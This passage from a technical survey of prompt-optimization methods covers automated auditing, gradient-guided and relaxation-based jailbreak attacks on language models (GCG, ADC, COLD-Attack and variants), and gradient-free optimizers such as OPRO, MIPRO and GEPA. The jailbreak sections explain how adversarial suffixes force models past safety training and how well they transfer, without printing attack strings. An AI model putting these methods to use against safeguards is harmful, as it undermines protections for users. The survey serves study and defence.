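The method also needs labelled examples. It did little better than chance on tests of paraphrase and entailment, though handwritten prompts did no better there.

### Searching for prompts and outputs together

An auditor may know what kind of failure to look for, such as a polite prompt that leads to an abusive reply, without knowing the exact words of either. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, therefore let the search change both. Their algorithm, ARCA, looks for the prompt x and output o that maximize

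φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x).

The auditing score φ measures how well the pair fits the auditor's description, and λ sets how heavily the search weights the model's probability of producing o. ARCA changes one token at a time, in the prompt or the output. It stops when φ is high enough and o is the text the model generates from x by always picking the most likely next token.

At an output token, the gradient of log p shows how changing that token would affect the probability of the tokens that follow, but not how likely the model was to write the token itself. For the last output token, the gradient is therefore zero. ARCA calculates the missing part exactly from one run of the model, which gives the probability of every candidate at that position.

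ARCA also improves the estimate for swaps to distant tokens. It averages the gradients at several randomly chosen tokens, whereas earlier methods used the gradient at the current token. In the earlier example with "tea", "coffee" and "gravel" at 0, 1 and 5, the slope at "tea" alone made "gravel" look best. The slopes at the three words are −2, 0 and 8, which average 2, and multiplying each word's position by 2 gives estimates of 0, 2 and 10. "Gravel" now correctly ranks last, although "tea" still ranks ahead of "coffee".

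Jones and colleagues audited the 762-million-parameter GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. They compared ARCA with AutoPrompt and with GBDA, which searches among adjustable vectors. In one test, each method searched for prompts that would make the model name each of the 100 US senators. On GPT-2, ARCA succeeded 72% of the time and AutoPrompt 58%. When the prompt could contain only lowercase tokens, the rates fell to 55% and 30%. GBDA never exceeded 5%. Some prompts exposed factual errors, such as GPT-2 completing "Oklahoma Senator" with a Texas senator's name. Others produced outdated facts, such as the name of a former governor.

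The gap was wider for specific three-token toxic comments. Among the comments that at least one method got GPT-2 to produce, ARCA's average success rate was 58%, against 29% for AutoPrompt and 4% for GBDA. When the search had to find both a non-toxic prompt and a toxic output, ARCA reliably found examples and AutoPrompt found none. ARCA also found French and German prompts that the models continued in English, while AutoPrompt again failed.

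An audit of this kind is unreliable if its score is inaccurate. Jones and colleagues first scored toxicity with a neural network, but the search found text that the network rated as toxic when it wasn't. They replaced the network with a simpler score that adds up ratings of individual tokens. They note that a failed search doesn't prove that a model is free of the behaviour.

Some failures carried over to GPT-3, a much larger model. Jones and colleagues gave it 100 prompts that had led GPT-2 to toxic comments. GPT-3 began half its replies with the same token as GPT-2 and produced toxic text for 20% of the prompts. They recognize that attackers could also use the tool, but expect that the chance to find and fix failures before release will outweigh that risk.

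### What GCG changed

For jailbreaks, Zou and colleagues' method, GCG, returned to a fixed target and a search very close to AutoPrompt. Both methods use gradients to shortlist tokens, then compare actual losses to choose one. AutoPrompt chooses one position in advance and tests replacements only there. GCG shortlists tokens for every position, tests a random sample of these swaps and makes the best one. Both test the same number of swaps per step.

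In the "blue" example, if AutoPrompt happened to choose the first position, the best text it could find would be "sky grass", with a loss of 1.9. GCG's pool covers both positions, so it could find "wet sky", with a loss of 0.9, in the same step.

Zou and colleagues compared the two methods with GBDA and PEZ, another method that searches among adjustable vectors. Each of the four methods optimized 20 tokens for 500 steps. The researchers ran three tests on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna and Llama 2 and measured the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. In the first test, an attack succeeded if the model output a particular harmful string exactly. In the second, the researchers optimized a separate suffix for each harmful request and counted a reasonable attempt to comply as success. In the third, they optimized one suffix on 25 requests and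 tried it on 100 new ones.

| Method | Exact string: Vicuna / Llama 2 | Own suffix for each request: Vicuna / Llama 2 | One suffix, new requests: Vicuna / Llama 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GBDA | 0% / 0% | 4% / 0% | 6% / 0% |
| PEZ | 0% / 0% | 11% / 0% | 3% / 1% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% / 3% | 95% / 45% | 98% / 35% |
| GCG | 88% / 57% | 99% / 56% | 98% / 84% |

With a suitable loss, AutoPrompt was almost as good as GCG at getting Vicuna to comply, though it was published three years earlier as a way to study what models know. GCG's change mattered most on the harder tasks of forcing an exact string and finding one suffix that worked on many requests to Llama 2.

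The comparison between AutoPrompt and GCG is the fairest in the table because both ran 512 trials per step with a shortlist of 256 tokens per position. However, AutoPrompt tries swaps at only one position per step, which allows at most 256 different swaps, so some of its trials may have been repeats. GBDA and PEZ used much less computation. Each worked on 16 sequences at a time for 500 steps, a total of 8,000 forward and backward passes, while GCG used 256,000 loss evaluations.

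At each step, GCG tries 512 of the 5,120 swaps in its pool (20 positions × 256 candidates), so it has only about a 10% chance of trying the best one. The gradients add little computation, since they take one backward pass per step.

To find one suffix for many requests, Zou and colleagues start with a single request and add the next only when the suffix works on all the previous ones. This gave better results than optimizing for every request from the start. The program sums the losses across requests. It also sums the gradients, after limiting the length of each gradient so that no single request dominates. It can sum losses and gradients across several models in the same way if they share a tokenizer.

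Suffixes optimized on open models also worked on commercial chatbots of the time, with success rates from about 2% to 87% depending on the model. More optimization didn't always help. In one run, success on other models rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall, even though the loss on the models used in the search was still falling slowly. The suffix was probably becoming too specialized to those models.

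GCG combined existing parts, as Zou and colleagues acknowledge. Ben-Tov and Sharif describe it as a set of "subtle modifications" to AutoPrompt that had a landmark effect. Because such small changes can have a large effect, it is hard to predict which improvements to a harmless search tool will matter for attacks.

### Choosing better trials

Nearly all of GCG's computation goes into trials, so a better shortlist, or a better choice from it, can save a great deal of computation. In *Faster-GCG*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) compared the gradient's ranking of the shortlisted swaps with their real effects. Over 640 samples, the agreement was 0.044 on a scale where 0 means none and 1 means perfect. The gradient may still be useful for reducing a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens to 256, but it gives almost no information about which of the 256 is best.

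Their first remedy is to penalize distance, since the estimate is least reliable for tokens far from the current one:

new score = g(new token) + λ × distance between the two embeddings.

With λ = 3 in the drinks-table example, the scores of "coffee" and "gravel" change from −2 and −10 to 1 and 5, which puts "coffee" first. On a real model, the penalty raised the agreement from 0.044 to 0.285. This is still weak, but it makes the ranking informative enough to use. Faster-GCG therefore draws higher-ranked candidates more often, whereas GCG draws all shortlisted candidates with equal probability.

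Faster-GCG also keeps a record of the suffixes it has tested. GCG has no such record and adopts the best trial at each step even if it is worse than the current suffix, so it can return to earlier suffixes. About 6% of GCG's evaluations were repeats. With all three changes, Li and colleagues cut the number of evaluations from 256,000 to 32,000 and the running time by a factor of seven. The average success rate was 78% on five open models released between July 2023 and February 2026.

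Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, trace the poor ranking to the way the estimate mixes direction with distance. For a swap that moves the embedding by a vector Δ, the estimated reduction in loss is

−g · Δ = |g| × |Δ| × cos θ,

where g is now the gradient with respect to the embedding, and θ is the angle between Δ and the downhill direction. A move of length 5 with a cosine of 0.3 scores 1.5|g|, while a move of length 1.2 with a cosine of 0.9 scores only 1.08|g|. GCG would prefer the long move, although it points mostly sideways. Xu and colleagues instead shortlist tokens by the cosine alone. Only then do they use the full estimate, which sets each shortlisted token's chance of being drawn.

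Changing only this part of the search raised the success rate from 55% to 65% and reduced the average number of steps from 702 to 620. Giving GCG the same kind of weighted draw without the new shortlist left its success rate at 55%, so the improvement came from the direction-based ranking. Changing the loss had a much larger effect, raising the success rate to 100% in the same set of experiments.

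Momentum blends the latest gradient with gradients from earlier steps, so that a token that looks good at just one step has less influence. Zhang and Wei's MAC (2025) adds momentum to GCG. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, MAC raised the success rate by two percentage points on each of three models, for example from 54% to 56% on Llama 2.

Other changes affect how far the search moves at each step and where it begins. I-GCG, which Jia and colleagues published in 2025, can replace several tokens in one step and starts from a suffix already optimized on an easier request. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, it succeeded on every request to Llama 2. Its success rate was 68% in another test, where every search began from the same fixed suffix, even though it had twice as many steps per request. A good starting point can evidently help as much as a better search rule.

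### Predicting the gradient

If the estimates are this rough, an approximate gradient might work just as well. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) replaced GCG's backward pass with a linear formula that predicts the gradient from the model's internal activations partway through a forward pass. They fitted the formula in advance on examples from earlier GCG runs. The search uses the prediction only to choose which tokens to consider, and still selects among them by their actual loss.

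Success rates barely changed with predicted gradients. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, attacks succeeded 49% of the time with exact gradients and 51% with predicted ones for Qwen2.5-3B, 17% and 19% for Llama 2, and 5% and 4% for Qwen3-4B. Random suffixes, chosen without search, did much worse. Where the attacks worked at all, predicting gradients gave 2 to 2.4 times as many successes per second.

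That speed-up depends on the settings. In the original GCG, each step has one backward pass and 512 trials, so removing the backward pass would save very little time. Ciosek and colleagues' exact-gradient version completed an attack every 5 to 10 seconds, which implies far fewer trials. The formula also works only for the model, loss and type of prompt it was fitted to, so it is mainly useful to someone who runs many similar searches. That could be an attacker, or a developer generating examples for adversarial training, the defence that Ebrahimi and colleagues tried in 2017. Ciosek and colleagues acknowledge both uses.

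The reported gains are hard to compare across papers. When GCG optimizes a separate suffix for each request, its success rate on Llama 2 is 56% in Zou and colleagues' results, 54% in Xu and colleagues' and 17% in Ciosek and colleagues' HarmBench test. The three teams used different requests, budgets and judges. Some variants also change the loss or the starting suffix as well as the search. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran 14 optimizers with the same loss and equal computation to separate these effects.

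## Continuous relaxation: searching among vectors and returning to words

GCG and similar methods test hundreds of candidates per step because a gradient poorly predicts the effect of switching to a distant token. Gradients are accurate for small changes, so another family of methods replaces the tokens being sought with vectors of numbers that can be adjusted gradually. The program feeds these vectors to the model in place of token embeddings and updates them by gradient descent. Each step takes little more than one forward and one backward pass. Most services accept only text, so the final vectors must be converted back into tokens, which is difficult because the best vector may not be near any real token.

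### The projection gap

Suppose an image generator should paint a wall teal. Embeddings are single numbers, and the vocabulary has two words, "blue" at 0 and "green" at 1. The loss is 0 at position 0.4. From there it rises by 5 per unit towards "blue" and by 1 per unit towards "green":

| Input | Position | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best vector | 0.4 | 0 |
| "blue" | 0 | 2.0 |
| "green" | 1 | 0.6 |

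Gradient descent ends at 0.4, where the loss is 0. Projection replaces this vector with its nearest token, "blue", which raises the loss to 2.0. This rise is the projection gap. Of the gap, 0.6 is unavoidable, because even "green", the better of the two words, has a loss of 0.6. The other 1.4 arises because projection chooses the nearest word, and "green" is farther away.

In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) measured how little a vector's nearest words can reveal about what it does. They trained sequences of vectors that made GPT-2 Large perform five classification tasks, and added a penalty that pulled the vectors towards the embeddings of one of 62 unrelated texts, which were definitions of other tasks or random sentences. On film-review sentiment, accuracy fell only from 92.4% to 91.9%, although the words nearest to the vectors matched the unrelated text almost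 perfectly. Averaged over the five tasks, accuracy fell by about 1.4% of its original value and the word overlap was 94%.

The effect was stronger in larger models and with longer prompts. With only four tokens, the vectors could not both do the task and stay close to the chosen text. Khashabi and colleagues deliberately searched for such vectors, starting from the embeddings of the unrelated text, so their result shows that misleading vectors exist but does not show that ordinary training usually finds them. Their existence is still a serious problem for any method that optimizes vectors freely and projects them once at the end.

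### GBDA: adjustable probabilities

One remedy is to allow only mixtures of real tokens. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, did this in GBDA, a method for fooling text classifiers. For each position, the program keeps an adjustable score for every token in the vocabulary. It turns the scores into probabilities π and gives the model the average embedding:

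e(π) = Σⱼ πⱼ e(j), over all tokens j.

A mixture can still mislead. With 60% "blue" and 40% "green", the average embedding is 0.4 and the loss is 0. But if the program draws a real word with those probabilities, the average loss is 0.6 × 2.0 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 1.44. GBDA aims to minimize this second quantity, the average loss of real texts drawn from the probabilities. Drawing a word is a jump that has no gradient, so the method uses a smooth substitute called the Gumbel-softmax:

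π̃ⱼ = exp((θⱼ + gⱼ)/T) / Σᵥ exp((θᵥ + gᵥ)/T)

Here θⱼ is the score of token j, gⱼ is random noise drawn afresh at each step, and T is a temperature. If two tokens have noisy scores of 1 and 0, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27 at T = 1, but 0.99995 and 0.00005 at T = 0.1. A low temperature gives the model an input close to a single real token, and the noise changes which token that is from step to step. If the temperature is too low, the weights hardly respond to small changes in the scores, so the gradient becomes much less useful.

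The full objective adds two penalties to the attack loss:

attack loss + λ₁ × (improbability of the text) + λ₂ × (difference in meaning from the original).

The first penalty comes from a language model and the second from BERTScore, which compares words by their embeddings in context. After the search, GBDA draws texts until one fools the classifier. It cut the accuracy of a BERT news classifier from 95.1% to 2.5%, while the best earlier attack had cut it to about 10.6%. Because GBDA can draw any number of texts, it can also try them on another classifier that returns only labels.

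However, GBDA draws the word at each position independently. Suppose "clear sky" and "deep sea" both work, and the search gives the two words at each position equal weight. Half of the draws will be "clear sea" or "deep sky". This matters more when an attack must build a whole suffix than when it alters a few words of an existing article, which may be one reason GBDA did so badly in Zou and colleagues' jailbreak tests.

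### PEZ: taking the slope at real words

Wen, Goldblum and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, developed PEZ to find prompts for image generators and text classifiers. PEZ keeps an adjustable vector for each position, but it only ever runs the model on real tokens. It repeats three steps:

1. It finds the real token nearest to each vector.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss at those tokens.
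3. It uses that gradient to move the vectors, and leaves them where they land.

In the colour example, suppose the vector starts at "blue", where the slope is −5, and the step size is 0.06. The first step moves it to 0.3, which is still nearest to "blue". A method that projects after every step would put it back at 0 and repeat the same move forever. PEZ leaves it at 0.3, uses the slope at "blue" again and reaches 0.6, where the nearest word is "green". The slope there is only 1, so the vector drifts back slowly until "blue" is nearest again, then jumps forward. If the program returns the best-scoring prompt it has seen, as in *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models*, it returns "green" and avoids the 1.4 that simple projection lost. Wen and colleagues took the idea from the training of neural networks with binary weights, where the optimizer keeps a continuous copy of each weight.

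For images, PEZ used CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption matches a picture, to search for the eight tokens that best matched a target picture. Wen and colleagues gave these tokens to the image generator Stable Diffusion and measured how closely the new pictures resembled the original, using a larger CLIP model that was not used in the search. They compared PEZ with CLIP Interrogator, a tool that captions the picture with another model and adds phrases from a bank of more than 100,000.

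| Method | Tokens | Web images | Everyday scenes | Celebrity portraits | AI-generated art |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PEZ | 8 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| CLIP Interrogator | about 77 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| CLIP Interrogator, short | 8 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Free vectors | 8 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The free vectors did surprisingly badly, given that Stable Diffusion uses the same text encoder as the CLIP model used in the search. Similarly, lengthening the prompt kept improving the CLIP score, but the pictures were best at about 16 tokens. The extra freedom probably let the search exploit quirks of CLIP's score that were irrelevant to image generation. Restricting the search to a few real words seems to have helped on this task.

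When the search and the test used the same language model, free vectors scored highest, reaching 93.4% on film-review sentiment with GPT-2 Large, against 88.1% for PEZ and 80.8% for a template without an optimized prompt. Two earlier methods scored about the same as PEZ. The advantage of PEZ appeared when Wen and colleagues moved the prompts to other models, which is impossible with free vectors because embeddings differ from model to model. On a 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model, prompts from PEZ scored 72.4%, compared with 65.3% and 61.7% for the two earlier methods and 58.7% for the template alone. One of the earlier methods was a simplified AutoPrompt that followed the gradient and projected after every step but didn't test candidates, so these results don't show how PEZ compares with the full AutoPrompt.

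Researchers still use PEZ as a baseline. For example, *AdaBoosting Text Prompts for Vision-Language Models* (2026) adapts it to image classification for comparison.

### ADC: from mixtures to single tokens

Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, returned to mixtures of tokens, this time for jailbreaks. They found that projecting a finished mixture made the loss jump, because the optimized mixtures usually spread their weight over many tokens. Their method, ADC, therefore limits how many tokens each position may mix, and tightens the limit as the search succeeds:

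S = e^(number of target tokens the model still predicts wrongly).

After each step, the program keeps the S largest weights at each position, sets the others to zero and rescales the remaining weights so they sum to 1. For example, when S is 2, weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 become 0.625, 0.375, 0 and 0. With eleven wrong predictions, S is about 60,000, which is larger than Llama 2's vocabulary, so every token keeps its weight on that model. With two wrong predictions, S is about 7, and with none it is 1, which leaves a single token at each position.

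ADC also drops the softmax that GBDA uses to turn scores into probabilities. With a softmax, the gradient for a token's score is proportional to the token's current weight, so a token whose weight has fallen to nearly zero can hardly regain it, even if it has become the best choice. ADC adjusts the weights directly, which lets such a token regain weight.

The gradual tightening made a large difference. In the table, a judge model scored attacks on 520 requests:

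| Tokens allowed per position | Success on Vicuna | Success on Llama 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always 1 | 63.1% | 29.0% |
| Always 2 | 98.8% | 62.3% |
| Always 3 | 98.5% | 0.0% |
| Tightened during the search | 99.8% | 96.2% |

When the search used three tokens per position, it could find mixtures that worked well but failed on Llama 2 after projection back to single tokens. Allowing only one token per position restricted the search too much. GCG succeeded on 53.8% of the same requests to Llama 2, with slightly more computation.

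ADC was less successful than GCG at making Llama 2 produce an exact string (32.6% against 41.3%). Hu and colleagues also combined the two methods, running ADC from 8 starting points instead of 16 and, if it failed, passing its best suffix to GCG for 100 steps. This reached 75.4% with at most two-thirds of GCG's usual computation. Evidently, the relaxation found promising regions quickly, and token swaps were better at the final adjustments. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, also narrowed the projection gap by gradually sharpening a relaxation like GBDA's, though their attack had no success on the largest model they tested.

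### COLD decoding

Text generation research uses the same relaxation to control what a model writes. *COLD Decoding* (Qin, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) addresses tasks in which the text must fit something that comes later, such as writing the missing middle sentence of a story. An ordinary decoder writes from left to right without taking the ending into account. COLD starts with a complete draft and revises all of it at once.

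The draft, ỹ, holds an adjustable logit for every vocabulary token at every position. Each requirement i has a function fᵢ that is higher when the draft meets it better, and a weight λᵢ. Together they define an energy, which is low for good drafts:

E(ỹ) = −Σᵢ λᵢ fᵢ(ỹ), with p(ỹ) = e^(−E(ỹ)) / Z.

As in twisted sequential Monte Carlo, Z makes the probabilities add up to one and the program never needs to compute it. Qin and colleagues used three main kinds of requirement:

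- Fluency: the probabilities at each position should match what the language model predicts from the positions before it.
- Wording: the draft should share certain words or phrases with a given text, such as a list of keywords.
- Fit with later text: the model should find a fixed continuation r likely after the draft. The function is log p(r | ỹ).

As an example of the third, consider "The ___ barked all night", where r is "barked all night". Weight on "dog" at the blank makes r much more likely than weight on "piano" does, so the gradient shifts weight to "dog".

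COLD samples drafts by Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with random noise added to every step:

ỹ ← ỹ − η ∇E(ỹ) + ε.

Here η is the step size and ε is the noise. For example, if the energy of a single number x were (x − 1)², the slope at x = 0 would be −2. With η = 0.1 and a noise draw of 0.05, x would move to 0 − 0.1 × (−2) + 0.05 = 0.25. Without noise, gradient descent would settle in the nearest low point. The noise lets the search leave poor low points and makes repeated runs produce different drafts, most commonly low-energy ones. In theory, the samples approach p(ỹ) as the steps continue and the noise shrinks. COLD's samples are approximate because it stops after 2,000 steps.

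The last stage turns the draft into words. Taking the token with the highest logit at each position often gives clumsy text, because the requirements compete. COLD instead works from left to right. At each position t, the language model lists the k likeliest next tokens after the words already chosen, and the program picks the one that the draft scores highest:

yₜ = argmax ỹₜ(v), over the model's k likeliest tokens v.

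Suppose the text so far is "I would like a cup of" and the draft's logits are 7 for "gravel", 5 for "coffee" and 4 for "tea". If the model's two most likely tokens are "tea" and "coffee", the program writes "coffee", because it has the higher logit of the two. Restricting the choice to likely tokens closes much of the projection gap in fluency, though the chosen words may meet the other requirements less well than the draft did. When the task requires particular keywords, COLD adds them to the list of allowed tokens.

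Qin and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 XL without extra training. When the task was to fill in missing story sentences, human raters scored COLD 2.96 out of 5 for overall coherence, compared with 2.87 for an earlier gradient-based method and 2.70 for GPT-2 XL when it wasn't shown the ending. These differences are small, and the raters agreed only moderately well. When the model had to use given keywords, COLD included 94.5% of them, and NeuroLogic, a search designed for that task, included 91.0%. NeuroLogic's sentences were more fluent, scoring 2.53 out of 3 to COLD's 2.07. COLD's advantage was that it handled all these tasks with the same algorithm, changing only the energy.

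### COLD-Attack

COLD-Attack adapts COLD to jailbreaks. Guo, Yu and colleagues argue that the requirement that the attack succeeds is all that separates the search for an attack prompt from controlled generation. COLD should therefore work for attacks once its energy includes a suitable term. Their choice was the token-forcing loss from GCG:

E_attack = −log p(z | request + y),

where y is the text they are searching for and z is the opening of a reply that accepts the request.

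Apart from the sign, the attack term in COLD-Attack is the same function as COLD's "fit with later text" term, log p(r | ỹ). COLD-Attack replaces r, which was the end of a story in the 2022 version, with the start of a compliant reply.

Guo, Yu and colleagues could change the other terms to search for a fluent suffix, a rewording of the whole request, or a passage that links the request to a separate instruction about the reply's style or format. The table gives their results for fluent suffixes on 50 requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. A perplexity of 25 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens. Attackers want low perplexity partly because some defences filter out improbable text.

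| Method | Success: Vicuna / Llama 2 | Perplexity: Vicuna / Llama 2 | Minutes per request, Llama 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No suffix | 30% / 4% | not applicable | not applicable |
| PEZ | 6% / 8% | 5,408 / 7,307 | 8 |
| GBDA | 8% / 8% | 13,932 / 14,758 | 8 |
| GCG | 92% / 68% | 822 / 5,740 | 235 |
| GCG with a fluency penalty | 70% / 28% | 78 / 1,142 | 242 |
| COLD-Attack | 86% / 66% | 33 / 25 | 15 |

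COLD-Attack roughly matched GCG's success on these two models, produced far more natural text, and took about a tenth of the time or less. It was faster mainly because it made 16,000 draft updates (eight drafts, each revised for 2,000 steps), while GCG tested up to 256,000 candidates.

The comparison favours COLD-Attack in two ways. GPT-4 chose the best of COLD-Attack's eight results for each request, while GCG had only one. GCG also stopped as soon as a reply contained no standard refusal phrase, even if GPT-4 later judged that the reply didn't comply. With 50 requests, a difference of two percentage points is a single request. The gap in fluency is much too large for these factors to explain.

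### Testing the equivalence argument

Guo, Yu and colleagues kept almost everything in COLD, including the adjustable logits, the energy, the update rule, the fluency and wording terms, and the final decoding. They even kept the same number of steps and step size. This is strong evidence that work on controlled generation can save attackers development effort.

But the argument is weaker than it sounds as a claim about the two problems, because any search for text with a certain property becomes controlled generation if we add that property to the requirements. We can then run the algorithm on the new problem, but it may not succeed. GBDA combined an attack loss with fluency and similarity penalties in 2021, a year before COLD, and it did very poorly at jailbreaks.

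COLD's decoding step probably accounts for much of the difference in fluency. In COLD-Attack's energy, the attack term had 100 times the weight of the fluency term, and Guo, Yu and colleagues say the text is usually not fluent without COLD's decoding. So the formula that the two fields share may matter less than this step for turning vectors back into words, which its inventors designed for writing better stories.

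The added requirement also differs from fluency and keywords, which are properties of the text that the program can check directly. Whether an attack succeeds depends on the target model's whole reply, but the energy covers only the first few words of that reply, so COLD-Attack needed a judge to choose among its drafts. Safety training also makes the attacker's target text unlikely from the start, whereas nobody has trained the model to avoid a story's ending.

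Even in harmless use, the "fit with later text" term makes a draft less grammatical by pulling it towards a fixed continuation. When Qin and colleagues removed the term from the story task, the grammar score rose from 4.17 to 4.61 out of 5, while coherence with the ending fell from 2.88 to 2.75. The attack results show the same conflict between objectives. Adding a fluency penalty to GCG cut its success on Llama 2 from 68% to 28%. When Guo, Yu and colleagues also required reworded requests to convey a chosen sentiment, success fell in six of eight combinations of model and sentiment. COLD-Attack handles such conflicts better than GCG, but it doesn't remove them.

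PEZ did well on images and badly on jailbreaks, which is the clearest evidence that a shared formula does not guarantee success at both tasks. Computing effort explains some of this. In Guo, Yu and colleagues' test, PEZ ran for about 8 minutes per request and GCG for up to four hours. ADC's results show that relaxation can beat GCG at jailbreaks when it uses a similar amount of computation and a better method of converting vectors back to tokens. PEZ may also have done badly because it computes its slopes only at real tokens. ADC did much worse when restricted to single tokens throughout, though the two methods differ in other ways too.

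The scores also differ. A prompt can improve its CLIP score by matching only part of the image, and many different words will work. If the original picture shows a campfire under the stars, a prompt containing "campfire" will probably produce a closer match, even if the other seven tokens are nonsense. Nobody trained CLIP to resist being matched, either. A jailbreak, however, needs all its tokens to work together well enough to change how the model responds, and a half-finished suffix may be worse than none. Vicuna complied with 30% of the requests without a suffix, but only 6% with a suffix from PEZ.

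## Searching without gradients, and language models as prompt optimizers

Gradient-guided swapping and continuous relaxation both need a model's weights, which the developers of most leading chatbots keep private. A search can do without gradients if it has another way to propose changes and a score that shows which ones helped. The simplest methods propose changes at random. Newer ones use a language model to write the next prompt, and some also give it an explanation of why the last one failed.

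### Random, beam and evolutionary search

Random search changes a piece of the text at random, scores the result, keeps the change if the score improves, and tries again. In the earlier search for two words that lead to "blue", five of the six possible swaps lowered the loss, so even a random swap would usually have helped. With 20 positions and 50,000 tokens, useful swaps are much rarer, and a random search may need thousands of trials.

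The pieces being searched over can be larger than tokens. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) describes a random search over worked examples (sample questions and answers placed in a prompt). The method first runs the language model program on the training questions and saves every attempt that scores well. If the program gets 60 of 100 questions right, there are 60 possible examples. The method then draws several random sets of these, tries each set in the prompt and keeps the one with the highest accuracy.

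A search that keeps only its best text at each stage can miss a better final text. Suppose it is building a two-word instruction for arithmetic questions, and "answer" gives 50% accuracy while "work" gives 40%. If it keeps only "answer", it may find nothing better than "answer briefly", at 55%. Beam search keeps several candidates at each stage. With a width of two, it would also extend "work" and could find "work slowly", at 80%, though it would need about twice as many trials.

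Evolutionary search keeps a population of texts. In each generation, the program scores them, picks parents from the high scorers, and produces offspring by mutation, which changes one parent, or by crossover, which combines several. For example, crossover can combine the prompts "Show your working. Reply in one word." and "Guess if unsure. State the units." into "Show your working. State the units.", which a single-token swap could not do. Crossover is most useful when the parts of a text work independently, as these sentences do.

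All three methods work without gradients, but they still need token probabilities if they use the token-forcing loss as their score. *REPRO* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) describes a random search of this kind for jailbreaks, which uses up to 10,000 queries per request. Scoring finished replies with a judge avoids the need for token probabilities, but a yes-or-no verdict gives the search little guidance, because a near miss and a complete failure both score zero.

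### OPRO: reading a list of scores

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced OPRO, short for "optimization by prompting". One language model, the optimizer, writes instructions, and another, the scorer, follows them to answer a set of training questions. At each step, the optimizer receives the earlier instructions with their accuracies, sorted from worst to best, along with a few sample questions and a request for a better instruction. It writes up to eight new instructions. The program measures their accuracy, adds them to the list and repeats the process.

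Suppose the list shows "Answer the question" at 40%, "Think first" at 55% and "Think first and show each step" at 63%. A language model can use the pattern in these results to suggest "Show each step, then check the result". Random search would only identify the third instruction as the best so far.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Google's PaLM 2-L model answered 34.0% correctly with no instruction and 71.8% with "Let's think step by step", a well-known handwritten prompt. OPRO's best instruction, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", raised this to 80.2%. OPRO also found "Break this down", which scored 79.9%, using a different optimizer model. Another published prompt with an instruction to work step by step scored only 58.8%, so a prompt's meaning alone is a poor guide to its accuracy.

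Yang and colleagues also tried the method on problems with known solutions, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities. GPT-4 found the best route in all five tests with 10 cities. With 50 cities it never did, and its routes were on average 11% longer than the best ones, compared with 133% for GPT-3.5 and under 10% for a simple route-building rule. These models are old, but researchers are still studying the limits of language models as optimizers. *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers* (2026) distinguishes failures caused by misunderstanding the structure of the problem from those caused by mistakes in carrying out the solution.

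### MIPROv2 and SIMBA: tuning whole programs

Many applications use several prompts in sequence. The first might write a search query, the second summarize the results and the third answer the user's question. When the answer is wrong, the final score doesn't show which prompt caused the error. OPRO can be extended to these applications by giving every prompt the score of the whole application, but this makes the strong assumption that the overall score reflects the quality of each prompt.

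Opsahl-Ong and colleagues therefore designed MIPRO, which separates writing candidate prompts from working out which ones help. DSPy, an open-source framework for building and tuning programs that call language models, includes a later version called MIPROv2. The method has three stages:

1. It collects worked examples from successful runs, as in the random search above.
2. A language model drafts several instructions for each prompt, after reading summaries of the data and the program.
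3. The program tries combinations of instructions and examples on small batches of training questions. A statistical model learns from the scores and suggests which combination to try next.

DSPy's documentation calls the third stage "the discrete search stage". Two prompts, each with ten possible instructions and ten possible sets of examples, already give 10,000 combinations. The statistical model compares the choices that appear in high-scoring trials with those in the rest. If one instruction appears in 40% of the best trials and 10% of the others, the search will try it more often. Scores on small batches are noisy, so the program periodically tests the leading combinations on the full training set.

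MIPRO beat the other optimizers on five of seven tasks with the open model Llama 3 8B, by as much as 13% in accuracy. The largest gains often required good worked examples, while instructions mattered more when a task had conditional rules. The method needs no weights, gradients or token probabilities. Its main weakness is that it chooses among instructions drafted in advance, so it cannot use the scores to improve them.

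SIMBA (stochastic introspective mini-batch ascent), another DSPy optimizer, writes new prompt text throughout its search. By default it runs 32 training questions six times each and looks for those whose scores vary most. If the program succeeds on three of six attempts, for example, a language model can compare the good runs with the bad ones, which is impossible when every attempt fails. SIMBA then either has the model write a rule from that comparison or adds a successful run to the prompt as an example.

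SIMBA tests the new versions on the same batch and adds them to a pool. In DSPy's published code, it chooses which version to develop further with probability proportional to e^(score/0.2). A version with an average score of 0.6 is therefore e (about 2.7) times as likely to be chosen as one with 0.4. The user's measure of success only has to return a number.

In DSPy's *Tutorial* on advanced tool use, SIMBA raised a GPT-4o agent's accuracy from 35% to 61% on 300 held-out questions. DSPy's developers reported this result from a single run on one task.

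### GEPA: learning from written feedback

A program that fails often leaves useful text behind, such as an error message or a list of unmet requirements. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, built an optimizer that reads this text. GEPA stands for "genetic-Pareto". It divides the training data into one set for learning and another for comparing candidates, then repeats the following steps:

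1. Selection: it picks a prompt from the pool of candidates.
2. Trial: it runs the program on a few learning examples, recording the model's reasoning and replies, the scores and any written feedback.
3. Reflection: a language model reads the prompt and these records, works out what went wrong and writes a revised prompt.
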